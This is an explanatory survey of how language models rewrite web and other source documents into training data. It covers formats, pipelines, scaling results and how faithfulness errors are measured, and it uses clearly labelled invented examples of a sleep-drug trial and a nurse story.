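# Rewriting source texts with language models to make training data: formats, errors and checks

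## What rewriting a corpus means, and what counts as faithful

A corpus is a very large collection of text used to train language models. To rewrite one, a developer instructs a language model, called the rewriter, to turn each document, called the source document, into a new text, such as a cleaner article, a set of questions and answers, a table or a story. Another model then trains on the results, usually mixed with the originals. Most rewritten text is used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and some is used in fine-tuning, a shorter stage that follows and uses selected data.

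Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, proposed rewriting as a way to stretch a limited supply of web text, and the practice has grown quickly. According to *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025), the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using rewritten text or gaining from it by 2025. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, cited two trillion rewritten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in one Nvidia corpus, Nemotron-CC, and released another 486 billion.

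### How a model learns from text, and why good text is short

During pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Formally, the program lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. Corpus size is usually counted in tokens because a token is the smallest piece of data that triggers an update to the model (Our World in Data, 2026). The procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, so a wrong number in the corpus changes the parameters in the same way as a right one.

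Larger models need more tokens, and the supply grows slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock in about four years. The paper's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. These dates extrapolate from a trend, and the paper lists model-written data among the things that might let progress continue after the stock is used up.

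Good text runs short well before text in general. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who filter for the best results sometimes discard 99 per cent of the text they collect from the web. Villalobos and colleagues treated 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text as usable without much harm. Repeating good text in training helps for only about four passes, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026). Some languages have less text than English. Chinese, for example, makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

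One response is to look for human writing elsewhere. AI companies now buy printed books from before 2022, in lots of a thousand to a million, because those books contain no machine-written text (Toohey, 2026, *AI companies are buying up old books*). Rewriting instead produces more text from what is already in hand. It can repair pages that a filter would reject, or present a good page in several forms so that a model trains on the same facts in different words.

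### Rewriting a document and writing from memory

A language model can also produce training text without a source document, which the DatologyAI team call the generator-driven approach. In Cosmopedia, an open dataset of this kind, the model Mixtral wrote more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts on a preset range of topics. Every fact in such text comes from what the generator retained from its training, so the generator's gaps, biases and mistakes carry over, and developers need a large and expensive generator to get useful text. A rewriter takes its facts from the source document. Maini and colleagues could use a model of 7 billion parameters because they did not rely on it as a "knowledge bank".

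A doubtful sentence in a rewritten article can also be checked against one known source document, whereas checking a sentence in Cosmopedia means searching for evidence elsewhere.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Nguyen and colleagues have a 70-billion-parameter model work out the purpose of a weak web page and then write an improved version, deliberately drawing on the model's own knowledge. In the continuation format that Niklaus and colleagues tested, the rewriter extends a page in the same style, so almost everything it writes is new. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, suspect that much of the benefit of question-and-answer text comes from the rewriter's own knowledge when the rewriter isn't required to stick to the page.

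### An example, and the range of formats

A short passage makes the differences easier to see. Both the passage and the trial are inventions.

> In 2014 a hospital in Leeds gave a new sleep drug to 120 adults. After six weeks 54 of them slept longer, against 42 of 118 on a placebo. Two stopped because of headaches. The researchers said the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

It contains eight claims:

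1. The trial took place in 2014.
2. A hospital in Leeds ran it.
3. The treatment was a new sleep drug.
4. 120 adults received the drug.
5. After six weeks, 54 of them slept longer.
6. On the placebo, 42 of 118 slept longer.
7. Two people stopped because of headaches.
8. The authors said the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

Rephrasing changes a text's wording and order but keeps its content and the kind of text it is. The lightest rephrasing corrects grammar and deletes leftovers from web scraping, such as advertisements and stray fragments, without removing any claims. Heavier rephrasing rewrites the whole page in the style of an encyclopedia. The sleep passage might then open "A 2014 trial at a hospital in Leeds tested a new sleep drug" and still contain all eight claims. Many researchers use the word more broadly. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, apply "rephrasing"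 to every format they test, including tables.

Reformatting turns the source into another kind of text. In an example from Yu and Xiong (2026), a sentence about the United States military developing the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s becomes a question about the method's origin, with the country, the decades and the military in the answer. Niklaus and colleagues compared many such formats, including knowledge lists, textbook passages, FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. Some formats require more invention than others. A table of the sleep trial needs only the facts in the passage, and a word problem can ask what share of the drug group slept longer (54 of 120, or 45 per cent). But if the source has no numbers, a rewriter told to write a mathematics problem has to supply them itself.

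Stories, dialogues and scripts are at the far end. The rewriter invents characters, a setting and conversation to carry the facts, and doesn't present these inventions as facts. For example, a night nurse named Maya might add up the sleep diaries on her break and find that 54 patients slept longer. Inventing Maya is not an error, since *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats additions in creative writing as acceptable, and sometimes necessary, provided they introduce no false facts. But if Maya tells a colleague that the trial has proved the drug works, her line misreports the trial, and a model trained on the story sees that error in ordinary prose.

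Annotation falls outside this scale because it leaves the source's words unchanged. The model only adds text, such as a note after "placebo" explaining that it is a dummy treatment, so any errors it introduces are in the notes. The public question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC has a similar safeguard because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it keeps each raw document and puts the questions after it.

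### Faithful and true

A statement in a rewritten text is faithful if the source document supports it, whether or not it is true. Researchers who study summaries settled on this distinction before anyone rewrote text at scale, though their terms vary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as agreement with the source and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. According to the survey, some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

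*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that "according to the source, the statement is true". The test permits simple inference. If a source gives a musician's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, a reader will accept that he was 25 at the time. By the same test, the sleep passage supports both "45 per cent of the adults on the drug slept longer" and the statement that the two groups together had 238 people, so both are faithful to it.

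Some cases are hard to decide. Rashkin and colleagues let the evaluator choose how confident the reader must be. One example they describe as difficult is a statement that adds up the running times of three films, since the reader has to know that the three make up one trilogy. The sleep passage does not state which group the two people with headaches belonged to, so "Two people on the drug stopped because of headaches" is a guess, even though it sounds like a paraphrase.

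A true statement fails the test if the source doesn't support it. For example, a rewrite might place the hospital "in Leeds, in the north of England", which is accurate, but the passage doesn't include Leeds's location. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a starker example, in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the output gives 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A faithful rewrite also keeps the source's errors, so if the author of the sleep passage had mistyped 45 as 54, the rewrite would repeat 54. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test and treat it as something to measure separately.

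Human writers also add true details that are not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article covered a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and both the journalist's summary and a model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. The model's summary also named a Conservative politician, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, and a reader could not tell from the sentence alone which of the two details was true.

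Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them in summaries, although over 90 per cent of the outside material in the summaries they studied was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, went further and argued that many additions help the reader. In their example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary adds his first name and his office, President of the European Commission. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details from 800 summaries by a stronger model. Of these, 15.5 per cent were true additions and 14.8 per cent were additions that were false or that nobody could confirm. Both studies used summarisers much weaker than current rewriters, so the proportions are out of date, but some additions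 are still true and others false or impossible to confirm.

There are two good reasons to keep the rewriter from adding information to training data that isn't in the source. First, additions are hard to check. Cao and colleagues often had to search Wikipedia or Google to judge a single added detail, and nobody can do that by hand for a trillion tokens. Second, additions come from the rewriter, so a corpus full of them contains more of what one model had already learned and less of what many people wrote. Yu and Xiong (2026) accordingly define both rephrasing and reformatting as bringing in no outside information. However, a model may learn very little from a bare web page without added explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues accept outside knowledge for that reason. A developer can reasonably choose either policy, but allowing outside knowledge means the text can no longer be verified against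 its source.

### Added, contradicted and omitted claims

Three things can go wrong between a source and its rewrite. An added claim is a factual statement in the output that the source neither makes nor implies. A contradicted claim is a statement of the source that the output gets wrong. An omitted claim is a statement of the source that is missing from the output. All three appear in this rewrite of the sleep passage:

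> In 2014 a hospital in Leeds, in the north of England, tested a new sleep drug, a tablet taken at bedtime, on 120 adults. Six weeks later 54 of them were sleeping longer, compared with 42 of 118 on a placebo. Three dropped out with headaches.

The rewrite adds two claims, the location in the north, which is true, and the bedtime tablet. Its "three" contradicts claim 7, and it omits the authors' caution, claim 8. Coverage is the share of the source's claims that the rewrite keeps correctly, here 6/8, or 75 per cent. The source supports six of the rewrite's nine factual statements, so the faithfulness score is 6/9, or 67 per cent.

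Both measures are needed because each misses an error that the other catches. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) breaks the source into key points and sorts them into supported, omitted and contradicted. This measures coverage, but it does not detect additions such as an invented bedtime tablet. A faithfulness score detects additions but misses omissions. If the rewrite's only error had been the lost caution, every remaining statement would have had support and the score would have been 100 per cent, yet a reader could easily have concluded that the drug works.

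These categories differ slightly from the older pair that Maynez and colleagues use. They call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. "The Leeds hospital developed the drug" is intrinsic in their sense, since all its parts come from the passage. Here it counts as an added claim, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it.

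Both measures also depend on how the reader divides the text into claims. The list above includes "after six weeks" in claim 5. Counting it separately would give nine claims and raise the coverage of the same rewrite to 7/9, or 78 per cent. Counting claims also gives each one equal weight. Dropping the year and dropping the authors' caution each lower coverage by 12.5 percentage points, but only dropping the caution changes what a reader would conclude about the drug.

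## How a rewriting pipeline works and what it gains

In a typical rewriting pipeline, the developer chooses source documents, splits them into passages, prompts a language model to rewrite each one, cleans and joins the outputs, and mixes the result with original text. Maini and colleagues set this pattern with Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues at Stability AI replicated WRAP with small changes in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024). The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot then built a more careful version for its trillion-parameter model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

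### From source documents to training text

Rewriting often helps low-quality pages most. Pieler and colleagues turned three English web corpora into questions and answers and trained models on equal parts of rewritten and original text. Compared with training on the originals alone, average benchmark scores rose by 1.6 percentage points for CulturaX and 1.7 for C4, two corpora with ordinary filtering. They fell by 0.1 for FineWeb-Edu, where a classifier had already selected educational pages. Niklaus and colleagues, however, got a large gain from rewriting the best-rated FineWeb pages as tutorials, which raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 11.82 to 14.30. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Niklaus and colleagues included reading comprehension, where reformatted text helps most, while Pieler and colleagues tested mainly science questions and common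 sense.

Rewriters tend to shorten long inputs, so the next step cuts documents into passages. Maini and colleagues limit passages to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when rewritten. Pieler and colleagues break a document at its line breaks, cut any piece over 350 tokens at the end of a sentence, and then merge neighbouring pieces until they approach 350 tokens. The rewriter sees each passage alone, so if a cut fell just before "Two stopped because of headaches" in the sleep passage, it could not tell what "two" refers to. The Kimi team uses smaller pieces of about 256 tokens, but rewrites them in order and gives the rewriter the earlier context each time.

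The prompt then sets the form of the output. WRAP uses four prompts of a sentence or two each, for "extremely simple sentences that a toddler will understand", language "that only an erudite scholar will understand", English like Wikipedia's, and a series of questions and answers. In one published sample, the source sentence is about a share price that rose $2.11 to close at $21.51. The question-and-answer version has a question about the closing price and then one about the rise, and both answers are correct. The Kimi team wrote a wider range of prompts, meant to vary style and perspective without changing the facts. Most developers use an existing model as the rewriter, but in *RePro* Yu and Xiong train one to stay faithful to the source. In their later SynPro system, they update the rewriter as the main model learns.

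The raw output needs cleaning. Rewriting models often begin with a phrase such as "Here's a paraphrase", which WRAP's script deletes. Pieler and colleagues also drop passages shorter than 50 characters or longer than 5,000, and any that end in a letter, since a missing full stop suggests that the output was cut off. They then join the remaining passages back into documents. These rules check only form, so a fluent passage with a wrong number gets through, and the rejoined document loses every claim in the dropped passages. The Kimi team adds a fidelity check, which compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source before training, and describes it as an initial quality control.

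The last step is to mix rewritten text with originals, because rewritten text is cleaner and more uniform than what people write. Maini and colleagues used equal parts so that their models would still learn to handle typos and other noise. The benefit of mixing varies by format. Niklaus and colleagues measured a score of 12.32 with tutorials alone and 14.30 with an equal mixture, but when the rewritten format was mathematical word problems, mixing added only 0.11. Adding original text mainly restored performance on common-sense tests.

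### What the Kimi team tested

The Kimi team trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and treated good text as the scarce resource. A model can't absorb every fact on a dense page in a single pass, but many passes lead to overfitting, in which the model memorises particular strings of words and does worse on new text. To test whether rewriting could solve this problem, the team trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

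| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94 |

In each case the model saw the source's content about ten times. Variety between rewrites accounts for only 1.55 points of the 5.18-point gain. The other 3.63 points came from repeating a single rewrite instead of the original. The rewrite may have stated the facts more plainly or in a form closer to SimpleQA's questions, or the rewriter may have added facts of its own. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

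The team reported similar results on other large collections of factual text, but it rewrote each of these at most twice, compared with ten times in the test. For mathematics, it rewrote good documents as "learning notes" and translated material from other languages into English. It still considers factual accuracy across varied sources, hallucination and unintended toxicity to be unsolved problems with the method.

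### WRAP's results and costs

Maini and colleagues tested WRAP on much smaller models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, after having Mistral-7B rewrite 85 billion tokens of C4. On eight tests of general understanding, the largest model averaged 49.4 per cent when trained with originals and rewrites together, 47.4 per cent with the same originals alone, and 47.3 per cent with twice as many originals. On five tests of specialised knowledge, adding the rewrites to the same originals raised its average by 2.4 points to 45.5 per cent. TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, scored 45.6 per cent. Maini and colleagues concluded that rewriting speeds up learning roughly threefold but cannot supply new knowledge.

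By their estimate, producing the 85 billion rewritten tokens took about 25,000 hours of processor time, while training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens took about 6,000. Rewriting takes a smaller share of the total if a developer trains several models on the same rewrites, or one much larger model. It has also become faster. Niklaus and colleagues produced their FinePhrase dataset, nearly six times as much text, in about 14,700 hours, using newer processors and a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters.

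### Formats, rewriters and variety

To find out which formats work best, Niklaus and colleagues held everything else fixed. For each format, they had Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, rewrite pages from the best-rated part of FineWeb. They then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on equal parts of the rewrites and the same original pages, 21 billion tokens in all.

| Format of the rewritten half | Average score |
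|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.31 |
| Table with one question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| FAQ | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passage | 11.81 |
| None (original pages only) | 11.82 |

Paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia gained 1.3 points over the originals, and the five most heavily reformatted versions gained between 2.5 and 3.5. These larger gains are partly due to the tests, several of which consist of questions about a passage or a table. With a better rewriter, training on the table format scored 18.7 points higher than training on DCLM, a strong web corpus, on the reading test SQuAD, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing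 better training text with text that merely resembles the benchmark.

A high score is also weak evidence that the rewrites are correct. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, every output from the rewriter Qwen 3 contained a problem and a solution, while only 68 per cent of those from SmolLM2 had complete solutions. SmolLM2's more varied text nevertheless produced the better model. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse" in Qwen 3. In a sample of 10,000, more than 7,600 of its outputs began with the same word, and they think a model soon has little left to learn from such uniform text.

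Bigger rewriters help only up to a point, and the studies disagree about where that point is. Niklaus and colleagues got their best word problems from the one-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 27-billion version did worse (14.76). In DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb*, models trained on the output of Llama rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters averaged 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 per cent on 14 benchmarks, against 45.5 per cent without rewriting. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025), found 8 billion parameters better than 3 billion, and 70 billion no better than 8. Pieler and colleagues saw no clear trend between 0.5 and 7 billion.

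The threshold probably depends on how difficult the prompt's task is. When Niklaus and colleagues used the guided rewrite of Nguyen and colleagues, which requires planning before writing, a 4-billion-parameter rewriter beat the smaller ones. A rewriter's general ability is also a poor guide to how useful its text will be. Of the four rewriters that the DatologyAI team compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score itself but produced the most useful text.

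The DatologyAI team also argues that variety matters more as training gets longer. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, 40 per cent of them from the team's own varied mixture, scored 57.4 per cent. The same model scored 52.5 per cent with question-and-answer rewrites only, 52.2 per cent with Cosmopedia and 50.7 per cent with web text alone. Datasets in a single format gave an early lift and then levelled off. However, the datasets also differ in other ways. The team made its own mixture from selected high-quality pages and the question-and-answer set from ordinary ones, and Cosmopedia, at about 27 billion tokens, was so small that it had to be repeated many times. The comparison therefore shows that the whole recipe works, but not how much of the gain comes from variety. DatologyAI also sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

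### How much of the mixture to rewrite

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, to compare two kinds of model-written text. One was rewritten web pages, in Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The other was textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords, much as in Cosmopedia. They measured loss, the average of −log p on text outside the training set, and fitted it with the formula

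L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.

Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. The mixture with rewrites in Wikipedia-like English had the lowest estimated E of any mixture. Textbook chapters alone did worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. This supports keeping the rewriter tied to a source document, at least when its output makes up a large part of the mixture. The web text in this study was unfiltered, which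 makes improvement easier, and the benefit appeared to shrink as models grew.

For rewritten pages, the best share settled near 30 per cent. Niklaus and colleagues, by contrast, got their best scores with 60 to 80 per cent. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, largely resolve the conflict. Their formula lets E vary with R, the rewritten share of the training tokens, and adds a penalty F for repeating a limited stock of T original tokens:

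L(N, D, R, T) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

They also charge for the rewriting. Training costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The rewriter needs two per parameter to read a token and two to write one, so a rewriter with N_r parameters brings the total to

6ND + 4N_r RD

Suppose the rewriter has 1.7 billion parameters and R is 0.32. Rewriting then adds 21 per cent to the computation needed to train a model of the same size, but less than 2 per cent for a model of 22 billion parameters. Partly for this reason, the best share rises with the compute budget. On a broad collection of web text, it rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22. Roberts and colleagues then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the larger budget, and its loss came within 1.1 per cent of their forecast.

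The best share of rewritten text also depends on the test. It levels off at 77 per cent for question answering and reaches 100 per cent for mathematics and code. Kang and colleagues found a best share of 30 per cent when they measured prediction of ordinary text, which favours original writing. Niklaus and colleagues found 60 to 80 per cent using benchmarks full of questions and tables, so the two results are compatible.

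### Why rewriting helps

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why training on rewritten text helps. The rewritten text may resemble the way people use and test language models, pack more information into each token, expose a model to the same facts repeatedly without making it memorise one wording, or carry over knowledge from the rewriter. More than one explanation can be true, and most experiments change several of these factors at once.

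Style has a small but measurable effect on accuracy. The DatologyAI team raised the share of naturally occurring conversational pages in a web corpus from 3.7 to 50 per cent, without any rewriting. Average accuracy rose from 43.2 to 44.1 per cent, and most of that gain came by the time the share reached 20 per cent. Kang and colleagues found that plain web text was closest to the test texts in word frequencies but did not produce the best models. Neither experiment covers closer matches in style, such as between rewritten question-and-answer pairs and a reading test, where style probably matters more.

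Making text denser has a similarly modest effect. When the DatologyAI team had a rewriter summarise each page, a model trained on the summaries scored 46.7 per cent, against 45.5 per cent for one trained on the originals twice. Training on Cosmopedia, which needed a much larger generator, gave 47.1 per cent, and training on data from the team's full method gave 50.4. Summaries and condensed versions also ranked near the bottom in the format comparison by Niklaus and colleagues.

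Avoiding repetition doesn't explain the whole gain either. In the DatologyAI experiments, a model that read 10 billion tokens twice scored only 0.7 points below one that read 20 billion different tokens once, whereas rewriting with a good prompt gained more than 3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger role for fresh text. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 47.2 per cent when they doubled the pool of web pages to select from, and to 49.9 per cent when they added rewrites instead. Maini and colleagues also tried cruder changes, swapping in synonyms and deleting random words, but the resulting models did much worse than models trained with WRAP.

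The best test of repetition against reformulation is *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026). They took 36 documents that were new to the models they trained: computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. They then continued the training of existing models on repeated originals, on paraphrases, or on the same content as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. Every model saw the same number of tokens about the documents. In the set-up closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model gave these results on multiple-choice questions:

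| Training text | Facts stated in the document (%) | Inferences from the document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| New formats only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

New formats helped far more than new wording, even on facts that the original stated outright. However, the models trained only on new formats were worse at filling in the exact missing words of a sentence about a stated fact, so the originals were still useful. The advantage of new formats was slight at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

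Paraphrases helped mainly when batches were small. A batch is the set of passages a model processes before each parameter update. In a large batch, the other text already keeps the model from overfitting to a repeated document, so paraphrasing helps less. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. With a batch size of 96, Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, while Chang and colleagues, with a batch size of 2,048, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse.

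The rewriter does pass some of its own knowledge into the training data. Maini and colleagues saw their largest gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0 per cent and one trained on the originals scored 34.1. They suggest that the rewriter had corrected misconceptions. To check whether rewriting added knowledge, they measured how similar 1,000 originals were in meaning to their rewrites, and concluded from the high scores that the rewrites added no information. But in one of their own samples, the source is a turkey burger recipe that stops as the cook mixes in the spices, and the rewrite adds cooking times of about five minutes a side and two to three minutes under the grill. A similarity score for a whole passage can easily miss an addition of that size.

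Roberts and colleagues' results in mathematics and code support the same conclusion. At their largest budget, training on rewrites alone instead of originals cut the loss by 40 per cent in mathematics and by about half in code. Their rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites could contain knowledge from that data.

But rewriting also helps when the rewriter has almost no extra knowledge to pass on. Lee and colleagues used eleven rewriter set-ups to make their new formats. The trained model's accuracy on stated facts stayed between 38.5 and 40.5 per cent and was unrelated to the rewriter's knowledge of the subject. The least knowledgeable rewriter produced the most useful text. Roberts and colleagues built rewriters from the same limited text as the models they wanted to improve. They trained a rewriter once on 5 billion tokens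 of web text, then taught it to follow instructions with only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. It then rewrote the same 5 billion tokens for a new model of the same size.

At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture with rewrites had a lower loss on general web text than the best run on originals alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, rewrites lowered the loss on mathematics and code at every training budget, but on question answering they helped only when the budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes over the originals. The 1,000 example documents could have added a little outside knowledge, but hardly enough to explain gains this broad. A developer who forbids the rewriter to add facts should therefore keep much of the benefit, and would lose the most in subjects where the rewriter could add knowledge that the source lacks.

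## Turning documents into stories, dialogues and scripts

Stories and conversations need people, places and talk that most documents don't contain. A developer who rewrites documents into these forms has to allow such inventions and still catch false statements about the world.

Researchers know less about how these forms affect pretraining than about how questions and answers do, since none of the twelve formats Niklaus and colleagues compared was a story or a dialogue. There are other reasons to use them. *Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) cites research in which people understood and remembered science better when it was presented as a story. Companies offer podcasts that models write from documents, and some developers use stories to show a model how it should behave.

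### What a story needs

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to measure how story-like passages of web text are. Following narrative theory, they looked for agency (a character's point of view, feelings, reasoning, conflicts and changes of condition), setting (a time and place the reader can picture) and events that follow from one another. For pairs of neighbouring events, annotators judged which came first and whether it caused or enabled the other.

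By these measures the sleep passage is barely a story. It has a date, a place and a short sequence of events, but nobody in it has a point of view or anything at stake. It has one clear causal link, between the headaches and the two people who stopped. A plot would most naturally use a different link, from the drug to longer sleep, and the researchers said their trial was too small to establish it. A rewriter that wants a story has to fill these gaps, and might produce something like this:

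> At half past four the ward was quiet, and Maya pushed a cup of tea across the desk to Tom, who had not slept properly all week. "A hospital here in Leeds tested a new sleep drug in 2014," she said. "They gave it to 120 adults, night workers like us. It acts on melatonin." Tom asked whether it had worked. "After six weeks more than half of them slept longer," Maya said. "On the placebo it was 42 out of 118. Two people stopped because of headaches, and then there was a bigger trial." Tom drank his tea and watched the sky lighten over the car park, looking forward to bed for the first time that week.

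The story makes ten factual statements:

| Statement in the story | Compared with the passage |
|---|---|
| The trial took place in 2014 | Supported |
| A hospital in Leeds ran it | Supported |
| It tested a new sleep drug | Supported |
| 120 adults received the drug | Supported |
| They were night workers | Added |
| The drug acts on melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep | Added |
| After six weeks, more than half of them slept longer | Contradicted (54 of 120 is 45 per cent) |
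| On the placebo, 42 of 118 slept longer | Supported |
| Two people stopped because of headaches | Supported |
| A larger trial followed | Added |

The source supports six of the ten claims, so the story's faithfulness score is 60 per cent. The story also omits the researchers' caution about the size of the trial.

Each of these errors makes the story work better. Making the patients night workers like Tom gives him a reason to care about the trial. Melatonin explains how the drug might work, and the larger trial gives the episode an outcome. "More than half" is how someone might recall a result over tea, but it exaggerates the drug's advantage. The gap is about 9 points in the passage (45 per cent on the drug against 36 per cent on the placebo) and at least 14 in the story. The caution would have spoiled the ending, but without it the last paragraph encourages the reader to think that the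 drug works, even though it makes no claim about the drug.

### Telling the story frame from the facts

Maya, Tom, the tea and the car park make up the story frame, which is invented and which no reader would take as information about the trial. The ten statements need support from the source, even though a fictional nurse makes them.

The boundary is harder to draw when an invented detail implies something about the source's subject. If Maya had added up the patients' sleep diaries, a reader could reasonably conclude that the researchers had measured sleep by diary, which the passage doesn't mention. An invented "Dr Helen Marsh, who ran the study" also adds a claim, because the trial must have had a real leader, whereas Maya doesn't stand in for anyone real. Argese and colleagues studied a system that turns scientific papers into stories for particular kinds of reader, with one model planning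 the sections and another writing them. When they inspected the results by hand, made-up authors and affiliations were the most frequent fabrication.

Dialogue is also harder to check because it can include false statements on purpose. Tom might say he had heard that the drug cured everyone, and Maya might correct him. A checker that reads one line at a time would mark Tom's line as contradicting the source, though the exchange as a whole is faithful to it.

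Automatic detectors handle these distinctions badly. Argese and colleagues tried several on the same stories and examined the output by hand, without calculating error rates. One method looked up technical words and names in the most similar sentences of the paper. In a story about a medical imaging system called HERMES, it flagged a harmless comparison with Hermes, the Greek messenger god, but missed a real error. The writer had expanded FM as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models".

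Judge models made other mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B overlooked invented affiliations and flagged some names as invented even though they appeared in the paper. GPT-5.1 agreed better with the researchers but still penalised harmless context that the paper didn't mention. The team settled on a check that lists every person and organisation in the story and looks for each in the paper. This works when a story only explains a paper, but in the sleep story it would flag Maya and Tom and miss all four real errors.

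### How faithful podcast scripts are

In a podcast script, the host often asks questions that the source document doesn't answer, such as why a subject matters, what it means for ordinary people or what happened next. The expert can admit this, which makes for dull listening, or answer from the model's own knowledge. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) gives an example from NotebookLM, Google's tool for making podcasts from documents. A script based on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The remark is true, but it is unfaithful to the source because ChatGPT appeared five years after the paper.

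To measure how common such additions are, Dutta and colleagues collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five models (GPT-4o, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3) wrote scripts, one turn at a time, in which a host questions an expert. GPT-4o, as the judge model, then compared each turn with the document and scored it from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). A script's score is the average over its turns.

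GPT-4o's scripts scored highest, averaging 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest, but the 72-billion-parameter version did no better than the 32-billion one, and Llama scored about the same as both. Scores varied more between subjects than between models. Averaged over the five models, scripts from academic papers scored 3.38 and those from policy documents 4.05. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a model's prior knowledge of a field affects how closely it keeps to the document. Academic papers may also leave an expert with more to explain, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

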